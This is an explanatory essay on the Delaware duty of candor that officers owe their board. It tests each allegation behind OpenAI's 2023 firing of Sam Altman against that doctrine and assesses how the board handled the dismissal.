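# Officers' Duty of Candor to the Board and OpenAI's 2023 Firing of Sam Altman

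## What Delaware law requires officers to tell the board

Under the duty of candor to the board, a corporation's senior managers must tell its directors, truthfully and without waiting to be asked, what matters to the directors' decisions. The duty drew wide attention on 17 November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman and said he had been "not consistently candid" with them. OpenAI's parent was a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's statutes and court decisions define this duty for its officers.

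### Directors, officers and OpenAI in 2023

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The board appoints officers, such as a chief executive or head of finance, to run the business day to day. One person can be both a director and an officer, as Altman was.

Directors depend on officers for most of what they know about the company. Officers work in the business continuously, while boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, according to scholarship that the Delaware judge Laster cited in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Section 141(e) lets directors rely in good faith on officers' reports, so a director who trusted a false report may escape liability even though the officer who made it does not.

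Until OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit subsidiaries that built and sold its products. Microsoft and other investors in the for-profit side had a claim to a capped share of its profits but no vote on the nonprofit's directors. The nonprofit had no shareholders. Its six directors chose their own successors and served a mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (in OpenAI's definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. A fact that bore on this mission, such as a product being less safe than the directors believed, could therefore be important to the board even if it didn't affect revenue.

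### Candor to the board and disclosure to shareholders

Lawyers also use the word "candor" for a separate duty, the duty of disclosure to shareholders. When directors ask shareholders to act, for example to vote on a merger, they must disclose "fully and fairly all material information within the board's control", as the Delaware Supreme Court put it in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), quoting an earlier case. A fact is material to shareholders if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information available.

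Information is material to the board if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" as they carry out their duty of care in making decisions. Valihura, writing for the same court in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), took this separate definition of materiality from *Brehm v. Eisner*.

The same fact often passes both tests, but an officer can keep the board informed while the company misleads its shareholders. *Teamsters Local 237 Additional Security Benefit Fund et al. v. Dan Caruso* (2021) concerned the sale of Zayo, a fiber-network company. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, thought Zayo might have omitted a material conversation between its chief executive and the buyer from its statement to shareholders. But the court found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the chief executive "disabled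 the Board by failing to inform it about critical events". OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so the charge against Altman could only concern what he told the board.

### Where the duty comes from

Officers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for the corporation's benefit. Their duty of candor comes partly from a fiduciary's two basic obligations, loyalty and care. Under these, officers must not put private interests ahead of the corporation's, and they must act with adequate information and attention.

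Gantler v. Stephens established that officers owe a corporation the same fiduciary duties of care and loyalty as directors. Earlier decisions had implied this, and Justice Jacobs wrote, "We now explicitly so hold." First Niles Financial, the holding company of a one-branch savings bank in Ohio, had put itself up for sale in 2004. Cortland Bancorp bid $18 a share and asked for due diligence records. According to the shareholders who sued, the records never came from chief executive William Stephens, who stood to lose his posts in a sale, or treasurer Lawrence Safarek. Management told the board what had happened, they said, only after Cortland withdrew. The court allowed the claims against both men to go forward.

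The other source is agency law. An officer is an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Laster set out the rule from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The rule does not cover facts that the agent could not reveal without violating a superior duty to someone else. The principal's instructions override the rule, so a board can tell a chief executive in writing what it wants to hear about, which will make an omission much easier to prove.

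In Hampshire Group v. Kuttner (2010), the Court of Chancery applied this rule to corporate officers, who must tell the directors or a more senior officer any material fact that bears on their assigned work. An officer who falls short of this duty is liable for damages only if the failure to share information was "the product of gross negligence or disloyalty". Gross negligence in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness.

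### Reporting warning signs upward

The McDonald's decision extended the duty to officers who notice problems and fail to act. Shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, over widespread sexual harassment. Workers had filed coordinated complaints with the federal employment regulator and walked out in 30 cities. The shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had ignored these signs, failed to report harassment to the directors and harassed employees himself.

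Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight, which Delaware courts had until then expressly recognized only for directors. Officers must try in good faith to set up systems that give them timely information, so that they can inform the board. They must also address warning signs, known as "red flags", or report them upward. The duty normally covers only an officer's own area, so a head of sales is not responsible for the accounts. A chief executive's area is usually the whole company. Any officer with credible information that the corporation is breaking the law must act on it.

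Liability for failed oversight requires bad faith, which here means a conscious choice. The officer must knowingly make no good-faith effort to create an information system, or must "consciously ignore red flags". Overlooking or misjudging a warning is not enough. Officers seldom say that they chose to neglect oversight, so a court has to infer the choice from their conduct, and their inaction must be sustained, systematic or striking enough to support that inference.

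McDonald's is a trial court ruling, and some of the older authority behind it is tentative. In Tower Air (2005), a federal appeals court allowed a claim against airline officers who allegedly did nothing when the safety director told them of maintenance problems, but it was "less sure" about their failure to tell the board. The Court of Chancery went further in a 2009 case about the insurer AIG, inferring that two senior managers "chose to conceal their knowledge, despite having a fiduciary duty to speak", although both were directors as well as officers. But the duty to pass warnings upward does not depend on McDonald's alone, because the agency rule already covers most facts a board would want.

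### The test as five questions

Delaware judges have not reduced all this to a single checklist. In the order in which a person judging an officer would need them, the questions that the cases raise are:

1. Was the person acting as an officer?
2. Did the officer make a false statement, tell a half-truth or leave something out?
3. Was the matter material to the board?
4. Did the officer know?
5. Did the board already know?

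A chief executive can seldom avoid the duty of candor on the first question, because the job covers the whole company. Purely private matters fall outside the duty, but a personal financial interest in a corporate decision is not purely private. An officer who is also a director cannot avoid the duty by claiming to have spoken only as a director, because directors owe each other what Valihura, quoting earlier cases, called an "unremitting obligation" of candor.

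A half-truth is a statement that is accurate but misleading because of what it leaves out. Gantler gives an example involving disclosure to shareholders. First Niles told its shareholders that the board had rejected a merger offer after "careful deliberations", but the plaintiffs alleged that the directors had voted it down 4 to 1 without any discussion. Omissions can also breach the duty, because an officer has to volunteer important information whether or not the board asks for it.

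To judge whether a fact is material, it helps to identify the decision it would have affected. That may be a vote the directors took, or one they would have scheduled had they known. A fact is not material if a director would merely have found it interesting.

The legal consequences depend on what the officer knew. An officer who knowingly misleads the board breaches the duty of loyalty. An officer who did not know a fact but should have may have breached an agent's duty to pass it on, but owes damages only if the lapse was grossly negligent. The board counts as informed only if it had the fact itself. Telling a subordinate does not inform the directors, and telling one sympathetic director may not inform the rest.

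### Haley: did the board know enough?

John Haley, chairman and chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, led its negotiations to merge with the insurance broker Willis. The law firm Pillsbury described the merger as an $18 billion deal. Under the terms signed in June 2015, Towers shareholders would get 49.9 percent of the combined company and a special dividend of $4.87 a share. Together these were worth nine percent less than the market price of their stock, and many shareholders objected.

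That September ValueAct, an investment fund that owned about a tenth of Willis, showed Haley a three-page proposal for his pay for running the combined company. It could have brought him more than $140 million in share awards over three years, compared with about $24 million for his last three years at Towers. The court called this a fivefold increase, though the figures are closer to sixfold. In November, when the merger was short of votes, Haley negotiated the dividend up to $10 and the shareholders approved the deal. Some of them later sued, alleging that he had never told the board about the proposal and had sought only the smallest increase that would get the merger through.

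Three of the five questions were fairly easy to answer. Haley was acting as chief executive and lead negotiator. The alleged wrong was an omission. He knew about the proposal because ValueAct had presented it to him, and according to a ValueAct partner, he liked it but wanted "even more leverage". He had involved Towers' head of benefits, who was not a director.

The parties disputed whether the proposal was material and how much the board already knew. The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case because the directors knew that Haley would lead a larger company for higher pay, he had kept them generally informed about the talks, and the proposal was not binding. The Supreme Court reversed, four to one. Valihura wrote for the majority that the proposal had "altered the nature of the potential conflict" the board knew about. It was very large, and it arrived while the deal was in doubt, before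 the board authorized Haley to renegotiate. Although the proposal was not binding, that did not excuse Haley's silence, and the pay package he eventually received offered even more potential upside. The chair of Towers' compensation committee had also testified that he would have wanted to know about such discussions.

Justice Vaughn, dissenting, accepted the majority's legal principles but disagreed about the facts. Towers' own board had proposed Haley as head of the merged company and left him in charge of the talks, knowing that he would get a substantial raise. On the plaintiffs' account, Haley listened to a presentation, thanked the presenter, and gave no sign of bargaining over pay before the shareholders voted. Vaughn thought the committee chair's remark was too vague to show that the presentation would have mattered to the chair's decision.

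The main question is whether directors who know that a conflict exists also know enough about its strength. The majority's answer seems better on the facts alleged, because a board deciding whether to keep a negotiator in place needs to know how strong the temptation is. In light of Vaughn's objection, an accuser should still explain what the missing fact would have added to what the directors already knew.

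In Haley, the court ruled on the pleadings, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The decision establishes what would count as a breach without deciding whether Haley committed one. Valihura stressed that the court made no finding that he had put his own interests first.

It also concerned a financial conflict of interest. The formal test in Haley has three parts: the director had a material personal interest in the transaction, the director did not disclose it to the board, and a reasonable board member would have regarded it as significant. The agency rule and McDonald's are closer guides for the case of an officer who misdescribed a product's safety but had no money at stake. The law firm Morris James notes that courts have given less guidance on what is material to fellow directors than on what is material to shareholders, because such disputes seldom arise.

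### Fraud on the board

Fraud on the board is the most serious form of the breach. The leading case is Mills Acquisition v. Macmillan (1989), which arose from the auction of the publisher Macmillan. Its chief executive, Edward Evans, favored the buyout firm KKR over another bidder, Robert Maxwell, and tipped off KKR about Maxwell's bid. When the board met to choose a winner, Evans and Macmillan's president said nothing about the tip. The Delaware Supreme Court called their silence a fraud upon the board and refused to defer to the directors' decision, even though the directors had not known of the tip. In a passage Haley quotes, the court barred fiduciaries from using superior knowledge to "mislead others in the performance of their own fiduciary obligations".

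This is worse than an ordinary lapse because it affects the board's decision. The directors in Macmillan voted, but an insider had corrupted the process they were voting on. An untrue remark that had no bearing on any board decision would not fit the description, even if it reflected badly on the officer.

### Consequences, and who can impose them

The quickest consequence is dismissal. A board can remove a chief executive without first proving a breach of duty in court, and it may reasonably fire an officer for evasiveness that would never support a lawsuit. Laster remarked that an officer who told the directors he had no obligation to report to them "would not hold that position for long". An employment contract may, however, make removing a chief executive expensive.

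Damages are harder to get because the corporation must show disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence. To recover a loss, it must also show that the breach caused the loss. Outsiders who knowingly took part in the breach can be liable too, which is why the Haley plaintiffs also sued ValueAct.

Courts may also stop deferring to a board that was deceived. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. If an insider's deception rebuts that presumption, the court can examine whether the transaction was entirely fair in process and price.

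Since August 2022, a Delaware corporation has been able to use its charter to protect officers from damages for breaches of the duty of care, but only in claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf. The charter provision cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, or any claim brought by the corporation or on its behalf. It therefore would not protect an officer if a nonprofit sued in its own name.

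Most of the general corporation law applies to nonprofits. Section 114 extends it to corporations without shares, replacing stockholders with "members" and the board with a "governing body", and section 141(j) does the same for the rules on directors' powers and their reliance on officers. The fiduciary duties come from court decisions, and Gantler, Haley, Macmillan and McDonald's all involved business corporations. Applying them to OpenAI's nonprofit therefore requires an inference, but a fairly safe one, because directors need accurate information to serve a mission as much as they do to serve investors.

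In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144, which covers transactions in which a director or officer has a personal interest, but left the wider duty of candor unchanged. Such a transaction is now protected from legal challenge if it meets two conditions. First, all members of the board, or of the committee deciding the matter, must know the material facts, including the person's interest and their part in starting, negotiating or approving the deal. Telling only the chair would not be enough. Second, a majority of the disinterested directors must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. A transaction is also protected if it is proved fair or if disinterested shareholders approve it, though a nonprofit without shareholders cannot use the latter option. The amendments also presume that certain directors of listed companies are disinterested. The Advisors' Blog (2026) describes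 a ruling in which overcoming that presumption required "substantial and particularized facts", but OpenAI's nonprofit had no listed shares.

A claim that an officer misled the board normally belongs to the corporation, so the board decides whether to sue. To file a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the corporation's behalf, shareholders must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The McDonald's case shows how hard it is to meet this requirement. Five weeks after ruling that the shareholders had a valid claim against Fairhurst, Laster dismissed it in his *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023). The plaintiffs had argued that nine directors could not judge the matter fairly because they faced liability themselves, but he had already dismissed the claims against those directors.

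OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders who could sue on its behalf, so a suit would have had to come from the nonprofit itself, acting through its board, or from the state. Delaware's attorney general oversees charitable corporations formed there and can go to court to protect their assets. California's attorney general has similar authority over charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A lone director would have difficulty suing, because in Schoon v. Smith (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no shares sue on the corporation's behalf. A director of such a nonprofit who believes that the chief executive has misled the board must therefore either persuade a majority of the other directors or take the evidence to an attorney general.

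## Testing the allegations against Altman one by one

Two of the six main allegations against Altman would, if true, be clear failures of candor to the board. One is that he told directors a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not. The other is that he misreported one director's views to another while trying to remove Helen Toner. His silence about a Microsoft test in India could be as serious, depending on what he knew. The remaining three are weaker or mainly concern something other than what he told the board.

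Much of the sworn evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making business. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The witnesses included Altman; the former directors Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever; and Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023.

### ChatGPT's launch

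OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that the board had no warning and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She later repeated this under oath, adding that she was not surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Lopatto's trial coverage for The Verge (2026).

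Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her ties to Musk are a reason for caution, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

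Altman was acting as chief executive, he knew about the launch, and the alleged wrong is an omission. Some directors must have known too, since Sutskever was chief scientist and Greg Brockman was OpenAI's president, but that does not mean the other directors were informed.

It is unclear whether the lack of advance notice to the board about ChatGPT's launch was material. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers could already use closely related models. Few people at the company expected it to become hugely popular. Boards do not normally approve every product, and the public accounts mention no vote that advance notice would have changed. But this board's job was to see that powerful AI benefited the public, and releasing a chatbot to anyone with an internet connection bears on that job. A director could reasonably have wanted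 to know about the launch, but an accuser would have to show that it looked important beforehand.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Altman controlled the fund's general partner, the entity that makes a fund's decisions and usually collects fees and a share of the profits. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote in *The Optimist* (2025) that a director learned of a problem with the fund in the summer of 2023 by overhearing a conversation at a dinner party. The board took months to establish who owned the fund.

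Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. He said he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences" (Lopatto, 2026). He gave up control of the fund in 2024.

OpenAI's directors knew that the fund existed but not a central fact about it, much as the directors in Haley knew of a conflict but not its size. But Haley stood to gain a great deal of money, while Altman says he stood to gain none. If that is true, the allegation about the fund does not meet the first part of the Haley test, which requires a material personal interest in a transaction.

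The omission could still matter because of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules. Under rules announced in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in its for-profit partnership, and directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Although the fund was not a stake in that partnership, directors applying such rules need to know about any arrangement that could give a colleague a financial interest, even if he says he takes nothing from it.

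Altman's other investments come closer to Haley. He owned about a third of Helion, a nuclear-energy company due to supply OpenAI's data centers, and the stake was worth roughly $1.6 billion at the time of the trial, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he also confirmed an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran. McCauley testified that directors worried about undisclosed conflicts. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. Board minutes and his written disclosures should show who is right.

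### Safety approvals for GPT-4

In December 2022 the board was considering how to release GPT-4, which was unfinished. Hagey reported that Altman told the directors the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release, had approved three contentious features. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Hagey's book, describes Altman's statement as a misrepresentation.

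This allegation fits the duty of candor best. An officer made a specific statement to the directors about a subject they were considering, and documents contradicted it. Materiality is easy to show because directors who believe that a safety panel has cleared a feature have less reason to ask about its risks.

Altman's knowledge is harder to establish. He may have lied, repeated a subordinate's mistake, or confused a discussion with an approval. To tell disloyalty from carelessness, a board would need a record of his exact words, the panel's dated decisions, and whatever his staff had told him before the meeting.

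Toner's check also meant that the board did not have to make a decision based on false information. That would make it hard to prove that the statement caused a loss, but it does not make the statement true. Altman's general answer, given under oath, is that he was "not trying to deceive the board".

### Microsoft's test in India

At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety panel's required approval. According to Hagey, neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and an OpenAI employee told one of the independent directors about it in a hallway afterward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using OpenAI's models in the test, then confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4.

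Altman breached his duty here only if he knew that Microsoft had failed to get approval and kept quiet about it. In that case, the rule that officers must pass warning signs upward applies almost exactly. OpenAI's closest partner had bypassed a safety check while the directors were considering the same model's release, and they could not judge how well the check worked without knowing that. If Altman learned of the test only after the meeting, he did nothing wrong by not mentioning it there, but he would have had to report it promptly once he knew. The published accounts do not establish when he found out, so assessing this claim would require internal messages from late 2022.

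### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and Hagey reported that Kwon denied saying the model could skip the board's review.

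Officers owe the duty of candor to their superiors and the board. Murati was not a director and reported to Altman, so a lie to her would not in itself breach that duty. It could breach his duty of loyalty, however, if he was knowingly evading the company's safety rules.

The statement would bear on candor to the board if Altman expected Murati to repeat it to the directors, since an officer is still responsible for a false report sent through a subordinate. If the directors believed that every new model went through the panel, candor would also have required Altman to tell them that this one would not. AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test* quotes David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, as saying that "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen". His point concerns safety procedure, but a board that relies on a procedure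 also needs to know when management skips it.

Even if neither condition holds, directors can use the episode as evidence. If Altman misstated a lawyer's advice to get around the panel in 2023, his December 2022 statement about the same panel is less likely to have an innocent explanation. But he could have misunderstood Kwon, and Kwon's account would be the best evidence on that.

### The attempt to remove Toner

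In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board, and he was entitled to argue for that. Sutskever testified that the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had at one point supported her removal.

The allegation, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, is that Altman sought votes by lying to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. McCauley discussed the matter in her testimony. Toner had made a similar accusation in her 2024 interview, when she was not under oath.

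The board had six directors, so a majority was four. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were in favor, they needed only one more vote, so McCauley's supposed support could have decided the matter. A director who thinks a colleague has already agreed may also stop objecting. Altman was lobbying partly as a director, but that is no excuse.

Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker in December 2023 that, according to a person familiar with Altman's perspective, Altman accepted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. That defense is plausible if he passed on an ambiguous remark from McCauley too confidently, but much less so if she had said nothing of the kind. If he was trying to deceive the board, he failed, because the directors compared notes before any vote, but the attempt would still be a sound reason to dismiss a chief executive.

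| Allegation | Main evidence | Altman's reply | Strength as a candor claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | Sworn testimony of Toner and Zilis | Did not try to deceive the board | Moderate: clear omission, disputable importance |
| Startup Fund | Toner's unsworn account; Hagey's reporting | Temporary role, no money received | Weak under Haley, moderate as an omission |
| GPT-4 approvals | Hagey's reporting of what Toner found | Did not try to deceive the board | Strong if the panel's records confirm it |
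| India test | Hagey's reporting; Microsoft confirmed the test | Did not try to deceive the board | Strong if he knew at the time |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's sworn testimony | Denies misleading anyone in the company | Weak alone, because he said it to an officer |
| Removing Toner | McCauley's sworn testimony | Clumsy, not manipulative | Strong if his words were as alleged |

### How far to trust Sutskever's memo

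In autumn 2023 Sutskever sent a 52-page memo to Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the three independent directors. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains extracts from a deposition on 1 October 2025 in which Sutskever explained how he wrote the memo. The independent directors had already discussed his concerns with him, and one, probably D'Angelo, asked whether Sutskever had screenshots. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

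Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, as did much of the other material. The memo claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to Diane Yoon, who, according to the memo, was at meetings between Murati and Altman. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

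Sutskever also admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew "through secondhand knowledge", which he now believed was "an invitation for further investigation". The memo had suggested people for the directors to interview, including the OpenAI researcher Bob McGrew, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

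Sutskever was not neutral either. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". By the time of his deposition, however, he had financial reasons to side with Altman, because he still had a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He nevertheless said that he had learned no facts that changed his view. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had written the memo (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026).

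The memo is therefore more useful as a list of leads than as proof, although some of it was first-hand, such as Sutskever's complaint that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati's testimony has since strengthened the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, because she was describing a conversation she took part in. However, she learned from Kwon that Altman's statement was false. She also testified that by autumn 2023 Altman was "not always" candid with her. She now runs a competing AI company, and she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

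### The case for Altman

On 12 May 2026, Altman denied misleading anyone in the company and attributed the firing to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", SiliconANGLE reported. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so", according to DW. He also conceded that he had told the occasional lie, the Daily Journal reported. A truthful person might well admit this, and it proves none of the six allegations. But a general denial of bad intent does not explain why he told the directors that the panel had approved three features.

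Altman's defenders can make a stronger case than he did on the stand. The events of late 2022 took place at a small company growing very fast, and the directors kept him on for almost another year, though they could have acted sooner if they thought the lapses were grave. Sutskever's evidence partly answers this argument, because he thought removal was not feasible until several directors had left, but it accounts for his own delay better than for the other directors' silence.

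Another defense is that Altman avoided conflict, which Sutskever and Murati themselves complained about. People who dislike confrontation often let each person they talk to believe that they agree. The memo, for example, faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Two people could leave such conversations with opposite impressions even if Altman had not deliberately lied to either. This could explain much of the mistrust among his executives.

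Wanting to avoid conflict is a weak defense to a claim that Altman misled the board, because the duty of candor requires officers to deliver unwelcome news. An officer who knowingly gives directors a false answer to avoid an argument has still misled them. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he tells people things because he believes they want to hear them, "whether they're true or not".

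Altman may also have believed what he said, since a founder has to persuade investors and staff of things that have not happened yet. Sincere belief is a defense to a charge of knowing deception. It is a strong defense for forecasts, such as a prediction that a model will be safe by its release date, but a weak one for statements about what a panel had approved or what a lawyer had said, which Altman could have checked with one message.

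### Can small lapses add up to a breach?

The former directors base their case on more than a single lie. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing but "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. She had said in 2024 that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but that the four directors who fired him eventually stopped believing what he told them.

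None of the Delaware decisions discussed earlier holds that enough immaterial omissions add up to a breach. A shareholder or attorney general suing Altman would still have to identify statements or omissions that mattered to the board. But repetition can help prove such a claim. One wrong statement about a safety approval may be a slip, but several errors about the same panel, all making OpenAI look more compliant than it was, suggest that the speaker knew they were false. McDonald's allows a similar inference about neglected oversight.

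A pattern can also be material even when the individual incidents are not. Hearing about ChatGPT a week early may matter little to the board, but whether it can expect to be told about safety problems affects every decision it makes about the company.

This argument works only if the incidents have separate sources. The GPT-4 Turbo story appears in Sutskever's memo, Murati's testimony and McCauley's testimony, but all three seem to trace back to Murati and Kwon. By contrast, Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals herself, and McCauley knew first-hand what she had or had not said about removing Toner. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on Sutskever's memos and notes by Amodei, and called them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".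 Amodei's notes could be another independent source, although he left to found Anthropic and now competes with Altman.

A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving a breach. But before it treats the stories as a pattern, it should trace each one to the person who saw or heard the event and ask the chief executive for an explanation.

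## How the board fired Altman and what the WilmerHale review found

OpenAI's prior board did little to trace the allegations to their sources and did not ask Altman for an explanation before firing him. He was chief executive again within five days. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the firing, found that the directors had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. Its published findings leave open whether he breached his duty of candor.

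### Gathering evidence

A board that suspects an officer of misleading it can rely on what its members have seen, collect documents from insiders, or hire outside lawyers to interview witnesses. Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, according to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Some of the images in the memo were cellphone photos, apparently to keep the work off company devices.

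This secrecy protected Sutskever's sources, but directors who cannot reread a document will struggle to check it against what a witness tells them. Outside lawyers could have kept a copy where the company could not access it and started interviews. Sutskever recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to the people his memo named. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

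Delaware law largely lets directors decide how deeply to investigate. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) upheld the firing of Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive of the New England supermarket chain Market Basket. The directors had acted partly on rumors that he was preparing an employee walkout. When Demoulas objected that the rumors were hearsay, Laster replied that "the rules of evidence do not apply in business settings" and that deciding how much to investigate is a business judgment.

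Market Basket's directors took more care than OpenAI's. They suspended Demoulas while a law firm investigated, and dismissed him only after mediation failed. A suspension would have given OpenAI's directors time to secure records and question witnesses, though the staff might still have revolted.

### Deciding whether to confront Altman

Four of OpenAI's six directors favored removing Altman, so the effort would have failed if he had won over one of them. He had just been lobbying to remove Toner, who was one of the four. She said in her 2024 interview that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board once he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

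That fear was reasonable, but by acting on it the directors gave up their best means of distinguishing lies from misunderstandings. Altman could have told them who had briefed him on the GPT-4 approvals, or what he thought McCauley had said about Toner. They could have checked his answers against the documents, and a false answer to the assembled board would have been first-hand evidence of the dishonesty they suspected.

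The directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception only after firing him, in a call. People on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as a refusal to stop lying. Altman does not recall the exchange and suggests he may have meant that he tries to unify people.

Directors who fear a counter-campaign can question the chief executive at a board meeting, with lawyers present, and vote the same day. They can also give a general warning, as two directors of Allegro, a Texas software company, did about six weeks before the board removed the founder and chief executive, Eldon Klaassen. They told him that his job was in jeopardy.

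### Calling the meeting

A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. A majority that wants to remove a chief executive who is also a director must therefore hold a meeting that he is entitled to attend. How much it must tell him beforehand depends on whether the meeting is regular (on the board's normal schedule) or special (called for a particular purpose).

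The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014) that directors need no advance notice of the agenda for a regular meeting. Allegro's other four directors had decided in October 2012 to replace Klaassen. They held two preparatory calls and had lawyers draft the resolution, but told him nothing because he still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and employees. They voted him out at a regular meeting on 1 November. The court also held that the preparatory calls were not official board action.

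Klaassen also complained of deception. One director had emailed to ask whether Allegro's general counsel could attend to discuss a share redemption, when the lawyer was really there to help carry out the firing. The court said it did not approve of deception, but it did not decide whether this email went too far. Deception makes a board's decision voidable, meaning that a court can undo it unless the victim has lost the right to object. Klaassen had lost that right by helping his successor settle in and joining board committees. *Terminating the CEO*, a 2014 memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, warns that when boards remove a chief executive, "the urge to use minor deceptions is often strong".

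Special meetings carry more risk for the majority. In *Ghatty v. Mudili*, Will (2025) considered a vote by three of Altumind's five directors to remove the other two as officers. The meeting notice met the bylaws' requirements, but it did not mention removal and even proposed a bigger role for one of the two men. Will ruled that both kept their positions because a fair notice would at least have warned them that the board might vote to remove them.

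Delaware judges disagree about some older cases in which courts undid a chief executive's removal because the board had not warned the executive. Will cited two of them with approval. Laster considers them wrongly decided, because they gave chief executives extra notice so that the executives could use their own powers to block the board. In his view, the Delaware Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Bäcker v. Palisades left a narrower rule against deception. Under that rule, directors may stay silent about their plans before a regular meeting, but they may not lie about them or hide an important item in the notice of a special meeting.

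A majority planning a removal still owes the other directors a duty of candor. Its members may talk privately, but Laster wrote that they violate the other directors' right to be heard if they settle everything beforehand and make the meeting a formality. A board can set up a committee to keep sensitive discussions from a director with a conflict, as Market Basket's did. But creating a committee normally takes a board vote, which would have alerted Altman.

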